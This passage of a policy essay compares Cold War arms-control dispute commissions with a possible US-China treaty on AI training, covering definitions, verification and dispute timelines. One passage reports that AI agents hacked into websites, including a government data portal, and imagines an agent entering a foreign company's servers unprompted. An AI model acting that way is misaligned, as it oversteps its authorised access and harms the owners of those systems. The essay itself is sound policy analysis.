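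From then on, the two sides argued mainly about the remedy. The Soviets suggested freezing construction or reorienting the radar, while the Americans wanted it demolished. The Soviets also proposed a deal that would cover the new American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, which they considered violations. The United States answered that it was only modernising early-warning sites that predated the treaty. Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet complaint had some technical merit, but it never gave the Soviets enough leverage to offset the American one.

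The two governments met in August 1988 for a scheduled review of the ABM Treaty. *National Security Decision Directive 313* ordered the American delegation to avoid technical discussion and to accept no joint statement unless the Soviets agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States also considered a second session of the commission unnecessary that year, although the commission's founding memorandum called for at least two a year.

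The messages in the State Department's *Editorial Note* show that the Soviets were more flexible in private. Over lunch on 24 August, Viktor Karpov, a senior Soviet arms-control official, told William Burns, the head of the American delegation, that his government recognised that the radar was in the wrong place. He suggested limiting its beam and letting Americans inspect it. Six days later he raised the possibility of operating it jointly. Burns rejected both ideas because the United States wanted to restore the years of warning that the treaty was meant to provide, which was impossible while the radar stood. The review ended on 31 August without agreement.

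In September 1989, six years after the Americans discovered the radar, Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in a letter to President Bush to dismantle it. The Soviet Union had conceded the violation. Podvig and Woolf attribute the change largely to Gorbachev's wish for further arms control. American officials had reportedly told the Soviets that it would be hard to persuade the Senate to approve START while the radar remained.

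### Ambiguities and violations

Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence under Reagan, told the Los Angeles Times that the commission was "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities", but that the problem was violations. He also argued that the Carter administration had settled its complaints by accepting Soviet violations.

The objection is partly right. Discussion can clear up a misunderstanding, but a government that knowingly breaks a rule has not misunderstood it, and may use the discussion to delay the other side's response. The Soviet Union spent years defending the Krasnoyarsk radar with an explanation that its own representatives could not support.

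But Perle described the commission's mandate too narrowly. Article XIII covered compliance as well as ambiguous situations, and the missed dismantling deadline violated an agreed procedure. His charge against the Carter administration fits only part of the record. The Americans accepted the Kamchatka radar and, in effect, the SS-19, but neither was a clear violation. In other cases, the Soviets stopped the suspicious radar tests and removed the net over the test silo, and the new silos turned out to be legal.

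The Reagan administration had trouble finding a better approach. By the time of Perle's remark, it had accused the Soviets of 14 violations without acting on any of them. Pentagon officials wanted the United States to commit "offsetting violations." The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted the Soviets to resolve old complaints before any new agreement, and the State Department wanted clearer treaties. The eventual solution to the Krasnoyarsk dispute was closest to the agency's approach. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty, insisted on demolition and made a new treaty depend on it.

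The commission might have achieved more if the Americans had made better use of it. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that it was active under Carter but that Reagan's first administration heavily downplayed it. That administration also had a political reason to publicise the violation. In March 1983 Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to defend the United States against missiles. Podvig and Woolf point out that the radar helped him answer critics who said the programme was incompatible with the ABM Treaty.

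### Later commissions

The later treaties set up similar bodies. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had the Special Verification Commission, START had the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and New START had the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

Much of the treaty commissions' work was routine. In October 1992 the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission corrected the START database before the treaty came into force. It raised the number of Soviet missiles in one category from 60 to 66, to include six that had been left out, and reduced the number of American training launchers from 11 to 10. It also replaced one Russian word for "any" with another in the inspection rules. If the parties had not corrected the missile count, an inspector might later have found six extra missiles and suspected a violation.

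The same commission later settled a much more important matter leniently. START prohibited Russia from adding warheads to an existing type of missile, and a new type had to be substantially different from the old ones. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Inspectors had no visible difference to look for, so the parties agreed that Russia would attach a red box to the front of the RS-24's launch canister.

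Podvig and Woolf think this would normally have been a violation, and that it allowed Russia to deploy hundreds more warheads than it otherwise could have. The United States apparently decided for political reasons not to object. The procedure prevented a dispute, but it did so by giving up the restraint that the treaty was supposed to impose.

Until it ended, the INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections stopped in 2001, and the parties then relied on their own intelligence. The United States raised a suspected violation with Russia in 2013 and made the accusation public the following year, but the treaty's Special Verification Commission did not meet to discuss it until late 2016. The United States first publicly named the missile, the 9M729, in late 2017 and explained the alleged violation a year later.

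The treaty allowed missiles meant for ships or aircraft to be tested from a fixed launcher to ranges beyond 500 kilometres. The United States believed that Russia had tested the 9M729 to a prohibited range from a fixed launcher, then tested the same missile over shorter distances from the mobile launcher it would use in service. Russia apparently insisted that these were different missiles. The Americans shared their evidence with some allies, but not with Russia or the public.

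Russia also objected, among other things, to American missile-defence launchers on land, because the US Navy used the same launchers for cruise missiles. Neither side satisfied the other, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. New START's commission did not prevent a breakdown either, as inspections under that treaty never resumed after 2020.

### Whether the procedures made a difference

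Podvig and Woolf conclude that disputes depend mainly on whether both governments are committed to arms control. Much of the record supports this. The Standing Consultative Commission settled most of its complaints in the 1970s, when both governments wanted SALT II. The INF dispute became unmanageable when neither government was willing to do much to save the treaty. But governments on good terms are more likely both to use a commission and to settle a dispute without one, so this pattern alone doesn't show how much the commissions contributed.

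Progress on disputes did not always follow the state of Soviet-American relations. In June 1985, when relations were poor and the Krasnoyarsk radar dispute was unresolved, the two governments reached a limited understanding on a technical rule about operating air-defence and missile-defence equipment at the same time. The Americans were still complaining in 1988 about two practices that it did not cover. By August 1988, relations had improved and the INF Treaty had just come into force, but the parties still could not agree on what to do about the radar.

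The SS-19 and Krasnoyarsk cases show how much a treaty's wording can matter. Relations were better in the early 1970s than in 1983, but the United States had no legal case against the SS-19 because the treaty did not define a heavy missile. It had a strong case against the Krasnoyarsk radar because the treaty specified where such radars could be, and visitors could check the location. Better drafting might not have solved the SS-19 problem, because the Soviets refused to define a heavy missile to avoid the restriction.

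Agreement on the facts also helped settle disputes. During the Krasnoyarsk dispute, both sides understood exactly what the Americans objected to, so once Gorbachev wanted a settlement, he knew what it would require. In the INF dispute, the parties never agreed on which missile Russia had tested. The Obama administration wanted Russia to admit a violation before discussing a remedy, while Russia claimed not to know what it was supposed to correct. Using the commission earlier might have narrowed that disagreement, but only if the United States had been willing to reveal more of its evidence.

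The United States also had time to wait for a change in Soviet policy. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, acknowledged that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security. The radar alone could not defend the Soviet Union, and building the rest of a national missile defence would have taken years. If the violation had given the Soviets a decisive advantage within months, resolving the dispute after six years would have made little difference.

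## Shared terms and procedures for disputes over AI training

Governments would have to settle a dispute over AI training much faster than they settled the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar, so they would have little time to negotiate what a term means once the dispute had begun.

To serve the procedural purpose, a treaty would need definitions that both governments accept and at least one duty to which they apply, even if only a duty to report. It would also need steps for handling complaints, each with a deadline, and officials on both sides with the knowledge and authority to answer. By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they had very little of the rest.

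### Five terms and their borderline cases

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a useful source of definitions, though its numbers are admittedly guesses. It accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by two leaders of MIRI. It sets the same limits on training as the draft by Scher and colleagues but would create different institutions.

The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including refinement after pre-training. Generating artificial data changes no parameters, so it apparently doesn't count, which would have settled one of the disputes in the earlier data-centre example. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that worked, is harder to classify. The attempts can take most of the computation. If the attempts and adjustments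 form a single process, all the computation counts. But if the developer saves the attempts and trains on them a month later, they look like artificial data and only the later training counts, even though the resulting model could be much the same.

The parties also have to agree on which chips the treaty covers. The draft applies its limit of 16 H100s to each cluster, and chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, have a fast enough connection or work together. Its definition of an AI chip can include hardware made for other purposes if it can be effectively repurposed, and leaves the details to an annex. If a gaming card had a sixth of the speed of an H100, a gaming café with 100 computers would have the power of 16.7 H100s, and the government would have to move the café's computers into a monitored facility. Exempting gaming cards in the annex would spare the café, which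 is not a concern, but it would also let a state exceed the limit by filling a warehouse with them.

The lack of a clear rule for aggregation, or adding linked runs together, is a bigger gap. The draft limits each run of further training to 10²³ FLOP, but its definitions leave unclear whether several runs on the same model count as one. Ten runs of 9 × 10²² would add up to nine times the limit. The treaty's agency would at least know about these runs and could object, because developers must report every run above 10²². But they don't have to report smaller runs, and about 110 runs of 9 × 10²¹ come to roughly 10²⁴. The treaty could fix this by adding up all the training that contributes to one model, but the parties would disagree about what "contributes" means when a developer trains ten models separately and averages their parameters, or trains one model on the answers of another.

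An incident is harder to define, because it may involve no forbidden training. Suppose an AI agent under test at an American company enters a Chinese company's servers without being told to. The Americans would call this an accident, but the Chinese might see it as an attack. The case is plausible, since The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI's agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. It also quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who doubts that either government would know how to assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

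The last term, a significant breach, separates violations that justify ending the treaty from those that call for a correction. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that an agreement needs this distinction because false alarms will soon destroy it if inspectors treat every technical bug as a deliberate violation. A run that reaches 1.02 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 2% over the limit, because the developer's estimate was slightly off is a borderline case. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, unauthorised development above the limits is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence, and such an attempt can justify a military strike if the strike is proportionate and a last resort. A 2% overrun should not meet that test, but the presumption still lets an accuser treat it as an attempt to build superintelligence. A tolerance of, say, 5% would help, though developers would probably start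 planning runs that use all of it, up to 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### The talks of May to November 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, after which China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The two countries had not formally discussed AI risks since 2024, according to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggested a dialogue on terminology and a way of communicating about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured exchanges on incident reporting, but thought China would not accept compliance frameworks defined by the United States alone.

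By September the US and Chinese governments were using different names for the technology. After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and said both countries had agreed to use the new term. Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry announced the same dialogue and channel but called the technology AI. They still used different terms after the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent on SI and the Chinese news agency Xinhua on AI.

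The White House uses "SI" to mean the same thing as "AI", so the term covers even the chatbot on a phone. This is harmless while everyone knows that the two terms are equivalent, but it could cause trouble in a treaty, because a ban on SI would then prohibit ordinary chatbots. The If Anyone Builds It draft reserves "superintelligence" for an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

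The US and China agreed to set up an incident channel, but the White House fact sheet did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, wondered whether the channel was for a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites people who told Reuters that in mid-November the channel was not yet operating and senior officials were still contacting each other directly.

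The Shenzhen meeting between Trump and Xi did not produce shared terms or procedures for disputes over AI training. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" without giving details. Asked what minimal safeguards would involve, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The firmest result was an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, which Bessent described in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human involvement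 is enough.

The lack of definitions in November, after only six months, does not show that either side was stalling, since the talks that produced SALT I took two and a half years. Practical obstacles also help explain it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that, in both countries, most of the people who know how to test advanced models lack the authority to make decisions, which rests with people who can't test them. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a process for deciding which systems count as a "covered frontier model", but the benchmark is classified, so the United States could hardly offer China a definition that depends on it.

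Both governments may also have little to report. The Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out that no American federal law requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents, and that leading companies in both countries don't provide the information the channel would need. An agreed definition of an incident could help, because a government can't easily order companies to report incidents until it has decided what counts as one.

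### Turning goals into checkable claims

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published a paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers that addresses part of this problem. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examine how a broad goal can become a concrete claim that another country could check. A limit on training might go through these stages:

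1. Goal: neither country secretly develops a much more dangerous model.
2. Rule: no developer trains a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
3. Claim: the 3,000 chips at a particular site did no training in March.
4. Evidence: records of what the chips computed, how much power they used and what passed between them.

Each stage is easier to check than the one before but less directly related to the danger. The claim about March could be true of a company that was building something dangerous within the limit or at another site.

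Shih and colleagues consider oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification to be complementary ways to check such claims. The methods in earlier proposals fit these categories quite well. Inspectors, auditors and whistleblowers provide oversight. A cryptographic record that the developer can't alter afterwards is closer to a proof, as is a repeated computation that gives the same result. Power meters, network monitors and security features in chips are infrastructure.

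Using more than one verification method helps because different methods fail for different reasons. An operator may deceive an inspector without being able to forge a cryptographic record. If two methods each miss a violation 30% of the time, and their failures are independent, both will miss it only 9% of the time. But if both rely on the same list of chips, and the list omits the chips in one building, both can miss a violation there. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes software, hardware and whistleblowers as sources of evidence, and warns that developers' own reports do not replace outside checks.

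The same exercise shows how weak the November understanding on military AI is. A checkable version might require an officer to approve each major operation. No army would let a rival's inspectors watch its command posts. An army could keep a tamper-proof log of approvals, but the log would show only that someone had pressed a button, and the rival would have to trust that the log was complete. A limit on training is politically much harder to agree to, but inspectors could at least count chips to help verify it.

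Shih and colleagues describe mechanisms at different stages of development, and they think practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will require more research and testing.

### Dispute rules in the two MIRI drafts

Like the mandate of the Soviet-American Standing Consultative Commission, Article XI of the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty lets a party raise an "ambiguous" situation as well as a suspected violation. It adds deadlines by requiring the accused government to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the accuser isn't satisfied, it can take the matter to an Executive Council of 15 states, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members.

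A majority of the council can order an inspection or find a violation, so an accused country can't block either by itself. The later draft by Scher and colleagues instead gives the United States and China a veto each. That version is closer to the Soviet-American model, and a great power seems more likely to sign it. Majority voting makes disputes more likely to end in a ruling, but the United States and China would have to accept that eight other governments could find either of them in violation.

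Even under majority rule, the accused keeps some control, because both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. To avoid delays, the treaty's agency would draw up lists of acceptable inspectors in advance. The agency could inspect suspected sites in any one country at most 20 times a year unless the council raised the limit.

The draft would keep information about declared runs confidential unless the agency found a violation. The agency would then have to give every party enough information to judge the finding. This requirement might have helped in the INF dispute, in which the United States never showed Russia its evidence. However, that evidence came from American intelligence, and the draft would not force a government to hand over its own intelligence.

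The treaty also allows its definitions to change quickly. If delay would endanger security, the agency's director-general can alter the FLOP thresholds immediately, and the change lasts 30 days unless the council extends it. This flexibility is useful when technology moves fast, but a training run that was legal when a government planned it could become illegal before it began. The treaty would also need a rule for runs already under way, or emergency changes would themselves cause disputes.

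### One disputed run, from alarm to closure

Suppose a declared site has 3,000 H100s that are supposed to be answering users' questions, but for five days the network monitors' records don't match this work. At 40% of peak speed, the chips can perform about 10²³ FLOP a day, so if they spent more than about a day in total training an existing model, they broke the limit on further training.

The mismatch alone does not prove a violation. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that it could come from an attempt to evade the rules, a random hardware error or a mistake in the checking software. The authorities would have to test the system beforehand to learn what its usual false alarms look like. Otherwise, a cheating party could blame any violation on a malfunction.

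The dispute might then proceed as follows. The five days for an explanation and the one day for access come from the If Anyone Builds It draft, and the other times are assumptions.

| Stage | What happens | Time for the stage | Day it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The monitors report the mismatch, and the other government complains | Immediate | 0 |
| Query | The operator's government explains that a monitor was faulty | 5 days | 5 |
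| Data | The operator hands over logs and power readings, and the agency repeats a sample of the work | 10 days | 15 |
| Managed access | The council approves an inspection, and inspectors enter within a day and stay for four | 5 days | 20 |
| Finding | The council decides whether there was a breach | 14 days | 34 |
| Closure | The parties agree on a remedy and a rule for similar cases | 7 days | 41 |

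Managed access, a term from the Chemical Weapons Convention, means that inspectors may see what they need while the host protects its other secrets. At a chemical plant, the host may cover equipment and log off its computers. At a data centre, those measures would hide the computers that inspectors need to learn about. Inspectors would need another compromise, such as running approved software on the operator's records and taking away only the result.

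The council should also be able to find that the evidence is inconclusive. It could then rule that the operator had failed to keep adequate records, without deciding whether anyone had trained a model. The remedy might be to replace the monitors and test the new ones jointly. For a prohibited run, the remedy could include deleting the model, though it would be hard to prove that the developer had kept no copy.

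Two existing agreements suggest that 41 days is realistic. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has ten days to answer a request for clarification. In a challenge inspection, the inspectors give at least 12 hours' notice of their arrival, and the host must give them some access to the site within 108 hours of arriving. They may stay for 84 hours, and their final report is due within 30 days of the end of the inspection. With the minimum notice, a challenge inspection takes about 39 days from notice to final report. But no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so the timetable is better evidence that governments would agree to such deadlines than that they would meet them.

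The 2015 nuclear deal gave Iran and international inspectors 14 days to settle a request for access to a suspected site. If they failed, a commission of the deal's parties had seven days to decide, and Iran then had three days to comply. The total was 24 days, compared with 16 in the AI example.

Complaints about Iran's compliance followed a separate process of up to 35 days, after which the complaining state could notify the UN Security Council. The old UN sanctions would return 30 days later unless the council voted to prevent it. Britain, France and Germany notified the council in August 2025, and the 30 days ran out in September. They considered the sanctions restored, but Russia and China did not recognise the result. Although the deadline had operated as written, the parties disagreed about whether the three countries had been entitled to trigger it.

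Forty-one days is about a ninth of the twelve-month response window at the start of a pause in Gan's model, and about a fifth of the 6.9-month window at which the agreement fails. Both fractions are small, but the procedure starts only after detection. If the accuser had to wait for the procedure to close before resuming training, the delay would have the same effect as a slow restart, and on Gan's numbers cooperation would be supportable until about month 13 instead of month 19.

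The 3,000 chips could complete a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten days, before the operator had finished handing over its logs. An investigation this slow can establish what happened and what to do about the model, but it can't stop the training unless the treaty has a way to halt the chips in the meantime.

### Whether terms are worth having without limits

A sceptic might say that definitions are useless in a treaty that sets no limits, because a government can't violate a definition and there would be no compliance to dispute. The Standing Consultative Commission had limits on missiles and radars to discuss, but the American-Chinese channel has no comparable obligations.

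This is a good reason to include an obligation, but the obligation doesn't have to be a limit on training. Two governments could promise to declare every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP within a week of starting it, and leave developers free to train whatever they liked. They would still need to agree on what counts as a run, how to add up linked runs and how to treat a late declaration, and a country that hid a run would be in breach. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 similarly regulated how American and Soviet warships behaved near each other without limiting their number.

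A duty to declare training runs would also give the two governments practice in settling disputes. If they disagreed about whether ten linked runs required a declaration, they could resolve the question while the stakes were low. Once a ceiling was in force, the same disagreement would amount to an accusation of cheating. But a developer has much less reason to hide a permitted run than a prohibited one, so a record of declarations without serious disputes would not show that the procedure could handle deliberate cheating.

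### Time for a cheat

A state that broke the rules could use the procedure to delay the other government's response. It could take all five days to answer, send thousands of pages of irrelevant logs and object to every inspector. Meanwhile, the other government might hold back to avoid seeming to prejudge the outcome.

The If Anyone Builds It draft partly addresses delays in disputes over declared sites. If inspectors can't get enough assurance that the chips are not doing prohibited work, the chips must be switched off until they can, so the accused bears the cost of delay rather than the accuser. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, leaving 3,000 chips idle for 41 days would cost about $6 million. That is a small sum for a government, but it gives the operator a reason to produce its logs quickly.

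Such a rule would tempt the accuser instead, since a government could shut down a rival's data centres by raising repeated alarms. If 100 sites of this size each had one false alarm a year, the loss would be about $590 million, not counting the customers who went elsewhere. A treaty would therefore need a stricter standard for switching chips off than for asking a question. It might also make governments pay for the unfounded alarms they raise, though that could discourage honest complaints.

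Switching chips off does nothing about a secret site. The procedure may even help an operator who is cheating, because a request for access warns them that someone knows about the site. The draft lets officials watch the site for the 24 hours before an inspection and search people who leave, but these searches won't stop a developer from copying a model to another building over a network.

The safest arrangement is to let the accuser prepare its response while the dispute procedure runs. It could reserve chips, assemble a team and keep its training code ready without breaking a ceiling on training. This would preserve more of the accuser's time to respond than cutting a few days from each stage. The other side might mistake the preparations for the start of a race, so the parties would need to agree in advance on what an accuser may do while it waits.

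### Talks as a substitute for limits

People who want a halt distrust procedure for a different reason, which is that leaders can announce a dialogue and claim credit for it while development continues as before. Bessent called the understanding on military AI one of the major achievements of the November trip, but said it would not affect competition between the two countries. The notes to the If Anyone Builds It draft recognise that governments might prefer smaller steps that only keep the option of a shutdown open, but advise against this on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time.

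The worry has some support from people who don't share MIRI's views. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026), an American national-security publication, warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself and distract from their intended benefits.

But talks can only displace limits that governments would otherwise have adopted. In November Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If he is right, ending the dialogue would not produce a limit on training. The objection would be stronger if the two governments were close to agreeing on limits and then settled for another round of talks. Supporters of a halt could guard against this by setting a deadline for each procedural step. If the governments still had not agreed on a definition of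 an incident after a year, for example, the dialogue would have visibly failed.

R Street has the opposite concern, that talks will turn into limits, and the White House shares it. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. An American government that holds this view may resist even a precise definition of a training run, because the definition would make a later limit easier to write.

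### Whether procedure leads to limits

The War on the Rocks analysis describes the American-Chinese dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, not arms control. They would not restrain development or change the balance of power, and they include no verification or enforcement. The analysis still describes the Cold War precedent as somewhat encouraging, because rivals agreed on such measures and sometimes used them.

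The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow is its main example. The United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. The hotline eventually led to a 1987 agreement on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals, whose role expanded in 2013 to cover cyber crises. In October 2016, President Obama used the channel to warn President Putin about interference in the American election.

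Over those fifty years, the hotline mostly led to more communication channels. The partial ban on nuclear tests came in the same year as the hotline, but negotiations had started in 1958, so the hotline can't have caused it. Washington and Moscow signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement one day before SALT I, which suggests that the same political will produced both, rather than one leading to the other.

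Shared procedures can make treaty limits easier to operate. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers carried the routine notifications required by both the INF Treaty and START, so the parties did not have to invent a system for each treaty. An AI channel could do the same if it had trained staff and agreed forms. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a dialogue with a coordinating group, technical and industry specialists, and a joint review after each incident. Officials who had reviewed a few accidents together would be better prepared to investigate a disputed training run.

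Voluntary procedures are also easy to abandon. In 2023, the year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement. War on the Rocks suggests that a departure from expected behaviour can still serve as an early warning. If a country that had declared every large training run for three years suddenly stopped making declarations, the change would alert its rival but would not reveal what the country was training.

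Framework conventions are treaties intended to lead from procedures to limits. Their members first accept general obligations and then negotiate protocols that make them specific. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, think this may be the most workable form for an international agreement on AI, but warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective. The ozone agreements reached binding limits within two years, but they are probably not typical. The 1992 climate convention led to binding targets in the Kyoto Protocol five years later, but the United States never ratified the protocol, and global emissions continued to rise.

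Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid convention, which would have a wide scope but include specific obligations from the start on issues where states already agree. They have a multilateral treaty in mind, but we can also ask where the United States and China already agree. Both governments agree that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons and that they should tell each other about serious AI incidents, but they have not agreed that anyone should limit training.

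A hybrid agreement between the two countries could begin by defining an incident, setting a deadline for reporting one and requiring a joint review afterwards. It could also define a training run and require declarations, if the American government were willing to go that far. It would leave a ceiling to a later protocol, which either government could refuse to sign. In July 2026, leading figures at the main AI companies asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Such tools and a shared vocabulary would shorten negotiations over a ceiling once both governments wanted one.

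## Whether international law exists to end conflict

An agreement that defined an incident, required declarations and set deadlines for complaints could operate for years without ending a single dispute between the United States and China. Many international lawyers would call that a failure. If law exists to end conflict, a treaty that only organises disagreement doesn't do what treaties are for, and procedure is a second-best aim for governments that couldn't agree on restraint.

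### The cooperation thesis

This objection rests on a view so common that lawyers seldom spell it out. In *The Work of International Law*, the law professor Monica Hakimi (2017) calls it the cooperation thesis, which holds that international law serves to curb disputes and promote shared goals. She uses "conflict" to mean disagreement and discord in general, not only war.

The thesis has a weak and a strong variant. On the weak variant, the shared goal is to curb conflict, so the main function of law is to deter, defuse or settle disputes between countries. On the strong variant, states also use law to pursue other shared goals, such as freer trade or a cleaner environment, which requires them to overcome their differences. On either variant, a dispute that stays heated for years is a sign that the law has reached its limits.

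Hakimi finds the thesis in very different writers. In 1964 Wolfgang Friedmann described a shift from a "law of coexistence", which kept states from fighting, to a "law of cooperation", which served their common interests, and he worried that ideological conflict would hold the shift back. Prosper Weil wrote that the essential functions of international law are to reduce anarchy and serve the common aims of states. Jens Ohlin thinks the whole point of international law is to make states worse off breaking the rules than keeping them. He concedes that if international law fails to do this, its status as law is in serious doubt.

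Critics of international law usually also assume that it should settle disputes and serve goals that everyone shares. Some call it ineffective because it can't stop powerful states from doing what they want, and others call it illegitimate because the strong use it to impose contested aims on the weak. Dodge and Hochberg make a similar argument against AI arms control, objecting that inspections would leave the rivalry between the United States and China unchanged.

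The Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi comes closest to an exception. He describes international law as a language for argument, flexible enough to justify or contest a decision. But he also says that the test of a legal decision is whether it helps resolve the underlying problem. Hakimi agrees that international law is a language for argument but rejects the assumption that the argument has to end in a settlement.

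### Rules that make disagreement possible

She begins her case with an example from the political theorist Don Herzog, a chess game between Sam and Emma. Each wants to win, and the rules allow them to compete. They can even quarrel about a rule, such as whether a player who touches a piece must move it, because they accept the rest. If Sam instead smashes a banana onto the board and glares at Emma without a word, he is being hostile, but Emma can't tell what he is doing or what would count as a reply.

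International law gives states that may have little else in common shared rules for arguing with each other. If a state accuses a rival of being reckless with AI, it is unclear what would answer the accusation. If it accuses the rival of using 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a particular training run when the limit is 10²⁵, the rival can give a definite reply, such as that utilisation was lower or that part of the computation doesn't count.

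Hakimi argues that law creates quarrels as well as channeling those that states would have had anyway, because a rule creates expectations, and with them new grievances. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a country that wins a case can put more pressure on the loser and sometimes restrict its trade. This gives governments a reason to bring complaints they might otherwise have dropped or settled quietly.

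Cooperation and conflict depend on the same mechanisms. When countries agree to cut tariffs, each gains a reason to exploit the others' lower tariffs by bending the rules, and a right to complain when the others do so. The United States and the European Union have historically been the WTO's most invested members and also its most frequent litigants. A treaty on AI training would work the same way. If it capped training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP that would otherwise have been a commercial project would give other countries grounds for complaint.

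Hakimi's boldest claim is that a dispute can be useful even if nobody ever resolves it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The nuclear powers have no intention of giving up their arsenals, so other states have complained for decades. The Marshall Islands took the matter to the International Court of Justice, which dismissed its cases in 2016 for lack of jurisdiction. Hakimi suggests that these disputes may hold the treaty together. A firm duty to disarm might drive the nuclear powers out, while a treaty with no disarmament duty at all would leave resentful non-nuclear states with nothing to appeal to. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe the same treaty without the duty to negotiate.

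Hakimi gives a further reason in *Constructing an International Community* (2017). Someone who makes a legal argument claims to speak for a group and its rules, not only for themselves, and so treats the group as real. When a group's members have little in common, legal disputes may be one of the main things that bind them. She adds that some conflicts are extremely damaging.

She concludes only that persistent conflict is not in itself evidence that law has failed, and that lawyers should study when such conflict helps and when it harms. She does not attempt that study herself.

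International law can do serious harm when states use it to start or enlarge a war. In March 2011 the members of NATO agreed not to intervene in Libya without a clear legal mandate, which in practice meant authorisation from the UN Security Council. Reluctant governments used this requirement as a reason to wait. Then the Arab League asked the council to authorise force, and the council did so within a week. In Hakimi's view, the authorisation made the intervention both more likely and larger. States then argued over whether "all necessary measures" to protect civilians included overthrowing Muammar Gaddafi, and never settled the question.

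The clause in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues that permits attacks on a rival's data centres could have a similar effect. A government that respects the treaty would hold back until milder pressure had failed, but would then have a legal argument for attacking. If the treaty's procedure ended in a finding of breach, a strike could be more likely than if the two sides had no procedure at all.

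### Iran before and after 2017

Hakimi's main example of useful conflict is the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. For years the United States pressed its case at the International Atomic Energy Agency and in the Security Council. Between 2006 and 2010 the council adopted resolutions that gave Iran new obligations and required or authorised sanctions for breaking them. The United States used the resolutions to persuade other countries to adopt harsher economic measures, while Iran tried to rally states to its side.

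She thinks this made the 2015 nuclear deal possible. The deal had been out of reach years earlier, and the long contest taught each side what the other would accept. She also claims that the contest drew the parties towards the agency and the council and away from war. She writes that it had this effect before the deal and "will have had this effect even if the deal unravels".

The deal unravelled after the United States left it in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching some of its uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran then suspended cooperation with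 the inspectors. UN sanctions returned in September, under the deal's own timetable, and the parties disputed that too.

Years of legal argument may still have helped to produce the deal, even though one party left it after three years. It is hard to say how much the argument contributed, because Iran also elected a more conciliatory president in 2013 and its economy was doing badly.

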